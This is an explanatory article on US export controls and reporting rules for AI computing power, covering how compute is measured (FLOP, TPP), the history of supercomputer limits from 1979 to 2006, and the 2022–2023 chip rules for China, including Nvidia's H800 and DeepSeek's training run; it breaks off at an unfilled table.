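# Export controls and reporting rules based on the quantity of AI computing power

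## How computing power is measured and how an export license works

Export controls on AI computing power are government rules that restrict who may buy, receive or rent the specialized chips behind modern AI systems. Reporting rules are less restrictive and require a company to tell the government when it assembles or uses a large amount of computing power, or "compute". The United States has written most of both kinds of rules. Its Cold War controls applied to supercomputers, and since October 2022 it has restricted sales of AI chips to China. Several later rules are also based on quantity, such as the total compute a country may import or the amount a developer may use for one model before it must report. The newest rule, from November 2026, concerns Chinese companies that use chips in other countries over a network. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency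 that writes and enforces US export controls, said the rule aims to stop customers from getting around the chip restrictions through data centers in third countries.

### Why governments count compute

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, which a computer adjusts as it works through training data. This process, called a training run, takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and more arithmetic has fairly reliably produced more capable models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) reported that the computing power used to train notable models had doubled about every six months and grown 350-million-fold in thirteen years. The computing speed a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, and developers made up the difference by buying more chips, until a leading model needed a building full of them.

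A large AI data center is hard to hide because it can cover several football fields and draw as much electricity as tens of thousands of American households, and its owner needs permits and a grid connection. Whoever holds the chips can also exclude other people, since two users cannot use the same capacity at once. By contrast, once someone publishes an algorithm or a dataset, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Officials can also add up the published speeds of chips, whereas there is no comparable number for the talent of a research team.

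The supply chain is also narrow, so rules that bind a handful of companies cover most of the world's supply of AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced ones, and one Dutch company, ASML, sells the lithography machines that print their finest features. A few firms also dominate design. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of all AI chip compute above 60 percent, with Google and Amazon holding most of the rest. Of the five main vendors that the research group Epoch AI tracks in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, four are American and the fifth, Huawei, is Chinese.

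Sastry and colleagues call compute a high-level proxy for what a model can do, since a better algorithm can produce the same ability with fewer operations. Compute therefore doesn't directly measure how dangerous a model is. They add that finding a data center does not reveal which models run inside it. Most AI compute goes into inference, the work of answering users' requests with a finished model, rather than into training. Amazon's cloud division put inference at 90 percent of its AI workload. A rule that counts chips will cover much ordinary commercial service as well as the training runs that worry governments.

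### FLOP, TPP and megawatts

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures an amount of computing work. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip or of a cluster, a group of chips networked to work on one task. Some rules set their limits in total FLOP and others in FLOP/s, and the two are often confused because their names are similar.

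Speed also depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. A 16-bit number takes up twice the space of an 8-bit number, and AI chips usually do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast. A figure in FLOP/s therefore means little without the number of bits. Lower precision harms AI training less than it harms most scientific work.

US export rules deal with this by multiplying the two. The definition of total processing performance (TPP) in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is

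TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The 2 is there because the industry counts each such step as two operations. So 2 × MacTOPS is simply the speed on the data sheet, and TPP is that speed times the number of bits. Where a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

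Nvidia lists the H100, its main AI chip of 2023, at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That speed relies on "sparsity", a feature that lets the chip skip zeros arranged in a certain pattern and that, by Nvidia's account, doubles the standard speed. BIS counts only the speed without sparsity, which is about 989 trillion operations per second. Multiplying 989 by the bit length, 16, gives roughly 15,800 TPP. The table repeats the calculation for other bit lengths and for the B300, a newer Nvidia chip, using its speed in Nvidia's 72-chip rack.

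| Chip and number format | Advertised speed (trillion operations/s) | Speed without sparsity | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 64-bit | 67 | 67 | 4,288 |
| H100, 16-bit | 1,979 | 989.5 | 15,832 |
| H100, 8-bit | 3,958 | 1,979 | 15,832 |
| B300, 16-bit | 5,000 | 2,500 | 40,000 |
| B300, 8-bit | 10,000 | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| B300, 4-bit | 20,000 | 15,000 | 60,000 |

The H100 has the same TPP at 16 and 8 bits, because halving the bits exactly doubles its speed. On the B300, Nvidia made 4-bit arithmetic three times as fast as 8-bit, which raises the chip's TPP by half without any change in its 8-bit or 16-bit speed. The 64-bit row shows why the rule takes the highest result. Rated only on the 64-bit arithmetic used in scientific simulation, an H100 would score below 4,800 TPP, one of the thresholds at which BIS places a chip in its most tightly controlled class.

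Analysts often convert everything into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same compute. This is better than counting chips because compute can grow faster than the number of chips. Epoch AI found that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it supplies to Google, rose about 65 percent in number between the second and third quarters of 2026 while their compute doubled; some 800,000 chips came to 2 million H100-equivalents. But the conversion depends on the measure of speed. A B300 equals about 3.8 H100s by TPP and about 2.5 by 16-bit speed. The H100 now serves mostly as a unit of measurement. When Epoch AI put the world's stock at over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

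TPP does not measure memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100, and so the same TPP, but its larger and faster memory makes it better at running big models. A US rule of January 2026 therefore capped both TPP and memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor. TPP also does not measure the speed of the connections between chips, which determines how well thousands of them work together.

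Electric power is the easiest measure for outsiders to check, using grid applications or satellite pictures of cooling equipment. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, but a server with eight of them draws 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. On that basis, Sastry and colleagues calculated that a cluster of 20,000 H100s needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. Estimating computing power from megawatts is much less certain, because newer chips do more work per watt and a large data center may use its power for tasks unrelated to AI.

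### The compute of a training run

The total for a training run follows from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds.

Utilization is the share of the theoretical peak that the chips actually deliver. It falls well short of 100 percent because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and because some of them break down. Take 10,000 H100s that train for 90 days at 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic. Ninety days are 7.776 million seconds, so

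10,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 × (7.776 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is a little under a third of 10^26, the threshold at which a US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report a training run. The same cluster would reach 10^26 after about 293 days, and a cluster of 32,500 H100s would reach it after about 90 days.

The result depends heavily on utilization, the input that outsiders can least observe. In the example, 30 percent utilization gives 2.3 × 10^25 operations and 50 percent gives 3.8 × 10^25. The count also depends on arithmetic precision. If the developer moved the whole run to 8-bit numbers at the same utilization, the count would double, though TPP would not change, because a threshold in operations counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one.

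Training a typical language model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, which provides a way to cross-check an estimate without knowing the hardware. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so training took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The example above is therefore about the size of a leading open model of 2024.

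### How a US export license works

An export license is permission from BIS to send particular goods to a particular recipient. BIS issues licenses under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods with military uses. Most goods under the EAR need no license. Whether an AI chip needs one depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

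BIS assigns a code to each item on its list of controlled items. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, in which the 3 stands for electronics. Code 4A090, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), covers servers and other computers that contain a chip above the limit. The entry for each code shows which groups of countries require a license. The most important here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Perkins Coie counted 22 of them in its summary of a January 2025 rule, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rules list Macau separately but treat it the same way.

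License requirements can depend on more than the buyer's address. In *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS stated that an exporter needs a license to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company operates. This requirement dates from November 2023 and covers, for example, a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia. An end-use control restricts exports for a particular purpose, whatever the destination. It normally applies only if the exporter has "knowledge", meaning that the exporter knows, or has strong reason to believe, that the forbidden use will follow.

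These duties still apply after a chip leaves the United States. If a dealer in Singapore resells it to China, the sale is a reexport and may need its own license, as may a transfer to a new owner within Singapore. Many of the chips never pass through the United States because TSMC makes them in Taiwan. For these, BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule, which applies US law to a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of a plant that depends on them. Advanced chipmaking uses American design software and machines at many steps, so in practice the rule covers nearly every leading AI chip. The version for advanced chips applies to shipments to any country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS kept this worldwide scope when it rewrote its chip rules in November 2026.

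An exporter who needs a license applies to BIS and states the total TPP of the order, added up chip by chip, according to the copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile. BIS then decides under a published policy. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless there is an exceptional reason to approve; under case-by-case review, it weighs each application on its merits. The policy can matter more than the license requirement itself. In January 2026, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for H200-class chips exported from the United States to China, on certain conditions, though the chips needed a license both before and after the change. Shipments of the same chips to China from third countries stayed under the presumption of denial, according to the Federal Register (2026). BIS also grants license exceptions, which let anyone who meets set conditions ship without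 applying for a license.

### Where a quantity limit can sit

The simplest limit applies to the computing power of a single chip. Customs officers and sellers can check a chip against it using the data sheet, but it doesn't cap the number of chips, so a buyer may order 100,000 that are each just below the limit.

A limit on the cluster more closely reflects what training requires. The 2023 executive order required owners to report any cluster in a single data center with fast internal networking and a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, or half as many in 8-bit. At 40 percent utilization, a cluster at the threshold performs 10^26 operations in 29 days. A slower cluster can perform as many by running longer, so a limit on speed does not by itself limit the size of a training run. The regulator also has to decide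 what counts as one cluster. The November 2026 rule, which has a limit of 12,000,000 TPP (about 760 H100s), counts data centers together if they operate as a unified whole.

A per-company limit is difficult to apply because it can be unclear which company the chips should count toward. BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) allowed exports of up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, to a single final recipient. Under such a limit, a buyer with several subsidiaries has a reason to present itself as several recipients. The owner and the user can also be different companies, because many AI developers rent their chips. Epoch AI keeps separate databases of who owns AI compute and who uses it.

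A country limit, or allocation, caps the total computing power that may be exported to a country over a period. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced, gave most countries an allocation of 790,000,000 TPP each, or roughly 50,000 H100s. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), exports to companies with a special authorization would have counted against a separate company allocation, so the total in a country could have exceeded its limit. Any fixed limit also becomes outdated, since Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

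Only a limit on the training run applies directly to making a model. It is also the hardest limit for outsiders to check, because the evidence is in the records of the developer and its cloud provider.

Each of these limits can come with a different legal consequence. A ban forbids anything above the limit, with no option to apply for permission. A license requirement forbids it until an official approves, which is close to a ban under a presumption of denial but can be a formality under a more lenient policy. A reporting duty leaves the activity legal. Under the 2023 order, a developer could train a model of any size if it notified the government and shared its safety test results. The 2025 exception for small orders combined permission with reporting. According to a summary on JD Supra, exporters had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP or more, about 200 H100s. Reporting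 burdens companies far less than being refused permission, though Sastry and colleagues warn that a government's records of commercially sensitive compute could become a prime target for spies.

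## Supercomputer export limits before AI, 1979–2006

The United States restricted exports of computing power for decades before it applied such limits to AI. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979 and earlier versions of that law, nearly every computer sold to a communist country needed the Commerce Department's approval. CoCom, a committee of the United States and its allies, had coordinated such restrictions since 1949, and in 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to align their controls on supercomputers. Officials wanted to keep fast machines away from foreign nuclear weapons designers, codebreakers and submarine hunters. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense departments, concluded that the policy had worked remarkably well, with few known cases of an adversary secretly acquiring a Western supercomputer.

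The personal computer made it impractical to require a license for every computer export. By the late 1980s, manufacturers around the world were selling millions of small machines through many dealers, and officials needed to set a speed below which computers would not need a license.

### MTOPS

From 1991 the Commerce Department rated computers by composite theoretical performance, an estimate of the maximum number of operations a machine could perform per second, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula combined the ratings of all the processors in a machine and counted arithmetic on short numbers as well as long ones. The Intel 386, a personal computer chip of the 1980s, was rated at about 6 MTOPS. In 1993 the official definition of a supercomputer started at 195 MTOPS, but by August 2000 the fastest mass-market microprocessor reached between 3,000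 and 4,000 MTOPS.

An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) already described fixed supercomputer limits as obsolete. According to the General Accounting Office's *Export Controls* (2000), an MTOPS rating depended mainly on a chip's clock rate and left out the time needed to fetch data from memory and the way processors were connected. Experts who met in 1997 found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

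### The Stanford test for a workable limit

Goodman and colleagues proposed that a useful limit has to lie between two bounds. The lower bound is the speed that foreign buyers can obtain whatever the US government does, either because they build such machines themselves or because too many are in circulation to track. The upper bound is the lowest speed above that level that an important military use requires. If the lower bound rises above the upper one, no limit will work and the case for controls is in doubt.

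To estimate the lower bound, they considered how small and cheap a machine was, how many the maker had sold and through which dealers, and whether the owner could add processors later. They assumed that a model became impossible to track about two years after its launch. In mid-1995 this put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. Among military uses, they found a group in weapons research starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and a second group, starting at about 10,000, that included battlefield surveillance and defense against anti-ship missiles.

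That left room for a limit between roughly 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, but the study projected that the lower bound would reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. It recommended that the government repeat the analysis at least once a year. It also suggested that most military uses of supercomputing already ran, or soon would run, on machines whose export nobody could control.

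GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticized the study behind the lower bound for offering no data to show that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were beyond control. The study's threshold for "too many to track" also ranged from 200 units to several thousand. GAO found that subsidiaries of American companies dominated the foreign market and that Japan and Germany had similar controls. China's best confirmed machines ran at about 2,500 MTOPS, and India's and Russia's at about 2,000. Commerce replied that counting foreign suppliers was a Cold War approach that made little sense now that goods crossed borders so easily. The agencies were partly answering different questions, since a computer that is hard to buy from a foreign maker can still be easy to get through a dealer.

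### The country tiers

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers, based partly on their weapons programs, export controls and relations with the United States. The table shows the speed above which a computer needed a license, at the start and after the August 2000 changes.

| Tier | Countries | Limit, January 1996 (MTOPS) | Limit, August 2000 (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
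| 1 | Mainly Western Europe and Japan | No license needed | No license needed |
| 2 | Much of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Central and Eastern Europe | 10,000 | 45,000 |
| 3 | About 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel | 7,000 for civilian buyers; 2,000 for military buyers | 28,000 for all buyers |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Sudan | Virtual embargo | Virtual embargo |

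These limits applied to each machine, unlike the country allocations of 2025. The 7,000 limit followed from the Stanford study, but officials could not explain to GAO why they had chosen 2,000 for military buyers. That speed was well within the range that the study considered uncontrollable.

Commerce issued 395 licenses for such computers in fiscal 1995 and 42 in fiscal 1997. Exporters now had to judge for themselves whether a customer in China or Russia was civilian or military, often without the intelligence that only the government had.

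### Advance notice and checks after delivery

Exporters sometimes failed to get the licenses they needed. In 1997, several American computers were found at Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and with a military user in China, all exported without licenses. One Russian laboratory had received 17 of them, and an IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

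Congress responded in the defense authorization act for fiscal 1998, which required exporters to notify Commerce before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Commerce passed the notice to the other agencies, and if any of them objected in writing within 10 days, the exporter needed a license. The act also required Commerce to inspect every such machine after delivery, a step called post-shipment verification. Before raising a limit, the president had to report to Congress on foreign supply, all the military uses the change would make possible, and the consequences for national security.

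The notices did help agencies catch some suspect sales. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) counted 938 notices between February 1998 and March 1999, more than half for sales to China. The agencies let 828 sales go ahead and required license applications for 101. Commerce approved 16 of those applications, denied 6 and returned 79 without a decision, which in practice blocked those sales. Nine of the 101 buyers had previously received American supercomputers without a license. Some exporters gave up on the application and shipped a machine below 2,000 MTOPS instead.

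In the first year, exporters shipped 390 computers that required an inspection, and Commerce inspected 104 of them, or 27 percent. It inspected 42 of 82 in Israel and 21 of 33 in Russia, but only 1 of 191 in China. Chinese authorities refused all such visits until June 1998, calling them a violation of sovereignty. After China agreed to allow some, Commerce still could not inspect 82 machines because the exporters had not obtained a Chinese certificate naming the user. US rules did not require that certificate until February 1999. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reported that the backlog of inspections in China exceeded 700 by January 2002.

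All 104 completed inspections were favorable, though one still in progress suggested that two computers might have been diverted to a military user. A favorable result meant that an official had seen the machine in the right place and noticed nothing suspicious, but little more. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that an owner could easily hide what a computer was doing, and that the inspectors had no training in computers. The only way to learn what a machine was doing was to study its internal records, which required experts and a very cooperative owner.

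### How fast the limit rose

The limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 rose 27-fold in six years:

| Date of change | Limit (MTOPS) | Multiple of previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

Counting from 1993, GAO found seven revisions and a nearly thousandfold increase.

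Forecasts from the computer industry largely determined these limits. In August 2000 manufacturers expected eight-processor servers running at 26,000 MTOPS to be common by early 2001, so the administration set the limit slightly higher, at 28,000. The change of January 2002 was based on a prediction that ten companies would soon sell servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which would approach 190,000 MTOPS. GAO contacted the ten companies and found that only Unisys was making such a server by May 2002. The other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinates export controls, still had a limit of 28,000.

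Military needs had little influence on the limit by then. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98 percent of the Defense Department's requirements, and its officials told GAO that the market and the practical reach of controls had determined the figure. In the Stanford test's terms, the administration was raising the limit as the lower bound rose and no longer considering the upper bound. The president also neglected military uses in his reports to Congress. GAO found that the August 2000 report covered 22 such uses, whereas a 1998 study had listed 172 that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS.

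### Clusters

Buyers could get around even a well-chosen limit on single machines by ordering many computers that needed no license and connecting them into a cluster. By 1999 people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts, two and a half times the limit the administration set in 2000. One research center in India, a tier 3 country, had a cluster. GAO concluded in December 2000 that clustering made the control system "ineffective".

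The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that connecting computers into a cluster added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost, but that the cluster performed at best about a third as well as the leading purpose-built parallel machines. Its owners also had to schedule jobs and move data by hand, without the software a manufacturer would supply. Clusters were unsuitable for problems that cannot be split among separate computers and for some battlefield tasks that need answers faster than a cluster could produce them.

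GAO collected 12 ideas for repairing the system, but most did not address clusters. Restricting the network equipment looked hopeless because companies around the world made it. Attaching a remote monitor to each exported computer would have required the buyer's cooperation, and officials doubted that a monitor could reveal what the computer was working on.

Offices within the Defense Department disagreed about how much clusters mattered. The offices for science and for technology security policy thought that foreign buyers could already build clusters faster than 190,000 MTOPS, and that this made all the limits pointless. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the Defense Technology Security Administration thought that buyers still faced serious obstacles. An October 2001 Defense Department study found that clusters did not match the overall performance of American stand-alone machines and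 were no reason to lift the limits on every class of supercomputer.

GAO moved closer to the second view in 2002, when it objected to the 190,000 limit partly because buyers would no longer have to struggle with clusters. This objection is compatible with its 2000 verdict, since a limit that a determined buyer can evade may still make that buyer spend money and time, but it makes "ineffective" look too strong.

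### Adjusted peak performance

In April 2006 the government replaced MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explained that the old formula gave computers made of cheap, widely sold chips scores similar to those of specialized computers that mattered far more to national security, mainly vector machines, whose processors apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once. Consumer chips had also become good at short-number arithmetic for multimedia, which inflated their scores up to twofold.

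The new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts only 64-bit floating-point arithmetic and gives extra weight to vector processors:

APP = 0.9 × V + 0.3 × S.

Here V is the combined peak speed of a computer's vector processors and S that of its other processors, both in trillions of operations per second. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT). The weights roughly reflect how the two types of processor performed on real scientific problems. The new limit for tier 3 was 0.75 WT, so a vector machine above about 0.83 trillion operations per second needed a license, as did any other machine above 2.5 trillion. At the lower weight, a single H100 would score about 20 WT.

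BIS acknowledged that it had considered Chinese clusters when setting the limit, because several of them, built from ordinary parts, already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers. Only one of the 29 computers that had needed a license between March 2002 and January 2006 would still have needed one under the new rule. The Defense Department wrote to GAO that controls "can only limit access to the most efficient and reliable computers". The requirement to inspect machines after delivery remained.

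Ignoring short numbers suited the scientific simulations that officials had in mind in 2006, but AI training relies heavily on short-number arithmetic, which TPP counts.

### Time gained and sales lost

The argument for the limits was that delaying adversaries was useful. Goodman and colleagues thought the United States benefited when adversaries had to spend more money, effort and time to obtain the same technology. A 1998 Energy Department study concluded that supercomputers would help China's nuclear weapons program more than any other country's, particularly under a ban on nuclear tests, when designers must rely on simulation. But the State Department told GAO in 2002 that most nuclear design work ran well on uncontrolled computers and took only slightly longer.

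Critics also pointed to lost business. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* cites a 1987 estimate by the National Academy of Sciences that export controls of all kinds cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year. The loss from supercomputer controls was probably small by 2001. Commerce received only 16 license applications that year for machines of 85,000 MTOPS or more. It approved six for sales to China and turned down at most one of the 16. Computer makers warned that foreign rivals would take the Chinese market, but Japan, the other main exporter, sold no such machines to China, Russia or India that year.

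It is much harder to say how much military capability the limits denied. For *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, the 1998 sequel to the Stanford study, Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer asked the US national security agencies which countries could put supercomputers to productive military use, and received few answers.

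## Limits on chips and supercomputers sold to China, 2022–2023

On October 7, 2022, BIS released a rule requiring a license to send advanced AI chips to China or to supply a Chinese supercomputer. BIS wrote in the Federal Register that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, to speed up military decisions and to track its own citizens. The older limit on whole computers, based on adjusted peak performance, stayed in force.

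### The chip test of October 2022

A chip needed a license for China if it met both of these conditions:

- its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length, came to 4,800 or more;
- it could exchange data with other chips, not counting memory, at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, adding up both directions and all its connections.

The first figure is an early version of TPP. A chip reaches it with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. The two thresholds closely match the A100, Nvidia's main AI chip before the H100, which scores 4,992 on that measure and has 600 GB/s of NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between chips. In August 2022 the government had already told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell China the A100, the H100 or anything comparable.

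Transfer speed matters because no single chip can train a large model. Developers split the work among thousands of chips, which must exchange results many times a second and sit idle while they wait for data. A chip that is excellent on its own can therefore be mediocre in a cluster if its connections are slow. The second condition also kept gaming hardware outside the controls. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, which went on sale the same month, scores about 5,300 on the first condition but exchanges data at only 64 GB/s.

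BIS reviewed most license applications under a presumption of denial. It expected the chip controls to add about 1,600 applications a year, but a year later it reported in the Federal Register that the whole rule had produced fewer than forecast, probably partly because Nvidia soon had chips to sell that needed no license.

### Supercomputers defined by volume

The same rule restricted supplies to any supercomputer in China, including chips too slow to need a license on their own. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that fits within 41,600 cubic feet and has a peak speed of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic or 200 petaflops in 32-bit. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. China's two fastest publicly ranked machines, Sunway TaihuLight and Tianhe-2A, had 64-bit peaks of about 125 and 101 petaflops.

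This was an end-use control, so it applied when the exporter knew that an item would help build, run or repair such a machine. BIS allowed no license exceptions and expected only five applications a year. It also tightened the rules for 28 Chinese organizations already on its Entity List, a register of buyers that face extra license requirements. One of them, the National University of Defense Technology, had used American processors in two supercomputers that BIS believed were used in nuclear weapons work.

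Because of the volume condition, the limit applies only to concentrated computing power. BIS explained that 41,600 cubic feet corresponds to 6,400 square feet of floor filled with racks 6.5 feet high, and that the volume may include the gaps between racks. If each rack takes up 4 by 4 feet, the space holds 400 racks with no aisles. An H100 performs 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so about 1,500 H100s reach 100 petaflops. At 32 chips per rack, they fill 47 racks, or about an eighth of the permitted volume. The limit therefore easily covers any modern AI cluster large enough to matter for training large models.

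Older or slower equipment can fall outside the definition of a supercomputer because it takes up too much room. Suppose a company runs ordinary servers that each perform 5 trillion operations per second, with 40 in a rack. It needs 20,000 servers to reach 100 petaflops, and their 500 racks occupy 52,000 cubic feet. The volume limit separates a dense machine from a warehouse of commercial servers, at least until the servers get faster. By October 2023, BIS was asking the public whether ordinary commercial data centers would increasingly count as supercomputers.

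An operator could also try to stay under the limit by spreading a cluster out. Three thousand H100s divided equally among three distant halls come to 67 petaflops per hall, but optical cables can join them into one system for training. BIS told one commenter that it meant processors "in the same location" on a fast network, not computers linked over long distances through the internet. Several halls on one campus fall between these two cases.

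Another commenter pointed out that an operator could buy a machine below the threshold and quietly enlarge it later with parts from other suppliers. BIS replied that it would keep adding supercomputer operators to the Entity List. It also said that exporters had to consider the information they received in the normal course of business, but did not need a signed statement from every computer user in China.

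Another weakness was that the definition doesn't mention 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which AI training mostly uses. Its 32-bit threshold of 200 petaflops is also ambiguous. Reaching it takes about 3,000 H100s by Nvidia's ordinary 32-bit figure, but only about 400 if Nvidia's TF32 format counts. TF32 stores numbers in 32 bits but multiplies them less precisely.

### The A800 and H800

Nvidia responded to the chip test by slowing its chips' connections. In November 2022 it introduced the A800, an A100 with its NVLink speed cut from 600 to 400 GB/s, and in 2023 it began selling the H800, an H100 with its NVLink speed cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. The limit applied to the combined speed of all of a chip's connections. The H800's other main link ran at 128 GB/s, which brought its total to 528 GB/s, still below the limit of 600. The rule also covered any chip that a user could reprogram to reach 600 GB/s,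 but Nvidia said the A800 could not be reprogrammed to do so.

The H800 kept the H100's full speed in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia reduced the chip's 64-bit speed from 67 trillion operations per second to about 1 trillion, which made it unsuitable for much scientific simulation but hardly affected its usefulness for AI. At that speed, a Chinese data center would need about 100,000 H800s to count as a supercomputer on the 64-bit measure.

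The H800's slower NVLink connections also mattered less than one might expect from the headline figures, because they joined only the eight chips inside each server. Data traveled between servers over a separate network at about 50 GB/s per chip in each direction, and an H800 cluster could use the same network as an H100 cluster. The reduction therefore did not slow the network between servers, which was the slowest part of a large cluster.

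The best public evidence of what the H800 could do comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training a leading open model on 2,048 H800s. The main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours, which is 54 days on that cluster. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the run took

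6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

or less than a tenth of the compute behind the largest Llama 3.1 model. Over 2.664 million hours, that amounts to about 35 percent of the H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high, so by that standard its utilization was about 17 percent.

DeepSeek's engineers worked around slow communication between chips by restricting each token to at most four servers, scheduling data transfers to run during calculations, and setting aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the traffic. They also avoided tensor parallelism, which splits each layer of a model among several chips and depends heavily on fast links. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the company attributed this last choice to the H800's limited NVLink speed.

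The limit therefore hindered DeepSeek but did not prevent it from training a strong model. It is hard to say how much the limit hindered DeepSeek, because the company did not repeat the run on H100s and some of these techniques would have saved money on any chip.

The cluster may have broken the supercomputer control, depending on whether TF32 operations count toward the threshold of 200 petaflops. Its 2,048 H800s reach 137 petaflops in ordinary 32-bit operations, at 67 trillion per second each, and more than 1,000 petaflops with TF32. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued in April 2025 that the cluster probably did break the limit.

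### The October 2023 thresholds

BIS concluded that chips below its 2022 limits could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. In October 2023 it rewrote the test and removed transfer speed from it (Squire Patton Boggs, 2023). In one reply to commenters in the new rule, BIS wrote that it had kept transfer speed, but the rule's thresholds do not include it. BIS also replaced the old speed score with TPP after companies complained that "operations" had no agreed meaning.

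A second measure, performance density, now accompanied TPP:

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimeters.

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and the area includes every processing die in the package made with modern, three-dimensional transistors. The two measures together sort chips into two classes:

| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, most powerful | 4,800 or more | Any |
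| 3A090.a, most powerful | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, less powerful | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b, less powerful | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

BIS kept the presumption of denial on sales to China of data center chips in the upper class. An exporter could sell chips in the lower class after notifying BIS and waiting 25 days, if the government did not object and the buyer was not military. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers were exempt below 4,800 TPP, and those above that limit were eligible for the same notification procedure. The RTX 4090 now exceeded the limit, and Nvidia produced a version for China, the 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

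BIS added performance density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several small ones. If an H100 were cut into eight equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,979, far below 4,800, but the eight together would match the original. Each would still have a density of 19.4, because speed and area shrink together, so the rule would place it in the upper class. If the H100 were cut into ten, however, each chip would have a TPP of 1,583, just under the 1,600 at which the density test begins. The rule as written allows this, though ten tiny chips need far more packaging and wiring than one large one.

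The table applies both rules to Nvidia's chips, including the H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 revision.

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | NVLink (GB/s) | License needed under 2022 test? | License needed under 2023 test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
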